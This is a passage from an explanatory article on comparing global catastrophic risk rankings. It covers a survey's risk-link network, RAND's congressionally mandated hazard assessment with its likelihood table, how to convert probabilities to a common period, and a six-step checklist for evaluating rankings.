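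The survey asked separately about links between risks. Each respondent saw ten randomly chosen risks and, for each one, picked up to five others it was likely to trigger. The Forum turned 934 people's answers into a network map, leaving out links that fewer than 25% of respondents had identified. The map shows how many people thought a link existed, not how strong it was. The map doesn't affect the severity ranking, although some respondents may have allowed for knock-on effects when scoring severity.

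### RAND's assessment

RAND carried out its study because Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. According to AEI, an American think tank, the law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. That leaves out permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. The law's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths.

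Willis and colleagues describe the likelihood and consequences of six hazards, and the evidence for each, but don't combine these into a score. Their report has a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, but global effects are uncertain |
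| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good temperature forecasts for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling, as of 2024 |

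Comparing the figures requires converting them to the same time period. Over 30 years, the chance of a large impact is about 3 in a million, and the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 0.2%. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is constant, an 80% chance over a century is about 38% over 30 years. Nuclear war could rank above or below a supervolcanic eruption, depending on which estimate one accepts.

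These are also probabilities of different outcomes. A large impact could cause human extinction, whereas many nuclear wars would not. The volcanic figure covers every eruption at the top level of the usual scale and comes to about 1 in 150 over a century. That is higher than the range ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but his range covers only eruptions as large as Toba, one of the biggest known.

One of RAND's charts is easy to misread as a risk matrix. The horizontal axis shows how widely the consequences would spread, but the vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood. A hazard in the top right corner would have global consequences and researchers understand it well, but it could still be extremely unlikely.

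RAND's clearest comparison is of whether each risk is rising or falling. Willis and colleagues expect the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade. They think the other risks are increasing, but can't determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI is changing. They also list countermeasures, which help in judging tractability. For example, space agencies might be able to deflect an asteroid with experimental techniques, but Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption.

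Interactions among hazards are one of the four factors that RAND thinks determine how these risks change. RAND begins its entry for AI with AI's potential to worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so it treats AI partly as an existential risk factor, like hazard C. RAND doesn't rank the hazards, so there is no order for these links to change.

### A checklist for other rankings

1. Outcome: find the smallest event that counts. "Pandemic" could mean 1,000 deaths in one country or 800 million worldwide.
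2. Period: convert every probability to the same number of years, and check whether the author assumes a constant yearly risk.
3. Severity scale: find out where the top category begins. If several hazards are well past that point, compare them separately.
4. Source of probabilities: check whether each one comes from past events, a model or opinion. For a survey, read the exact question.
5. Links: see whether the ranking includes each hazard's effect on the others, and whether it counts any catastrophe twice.
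6. Sensitivity of the order: change the weakest estimate by a factor of three, or move it by one band. If two hazards change places, treat them as tied until there is better evidence.
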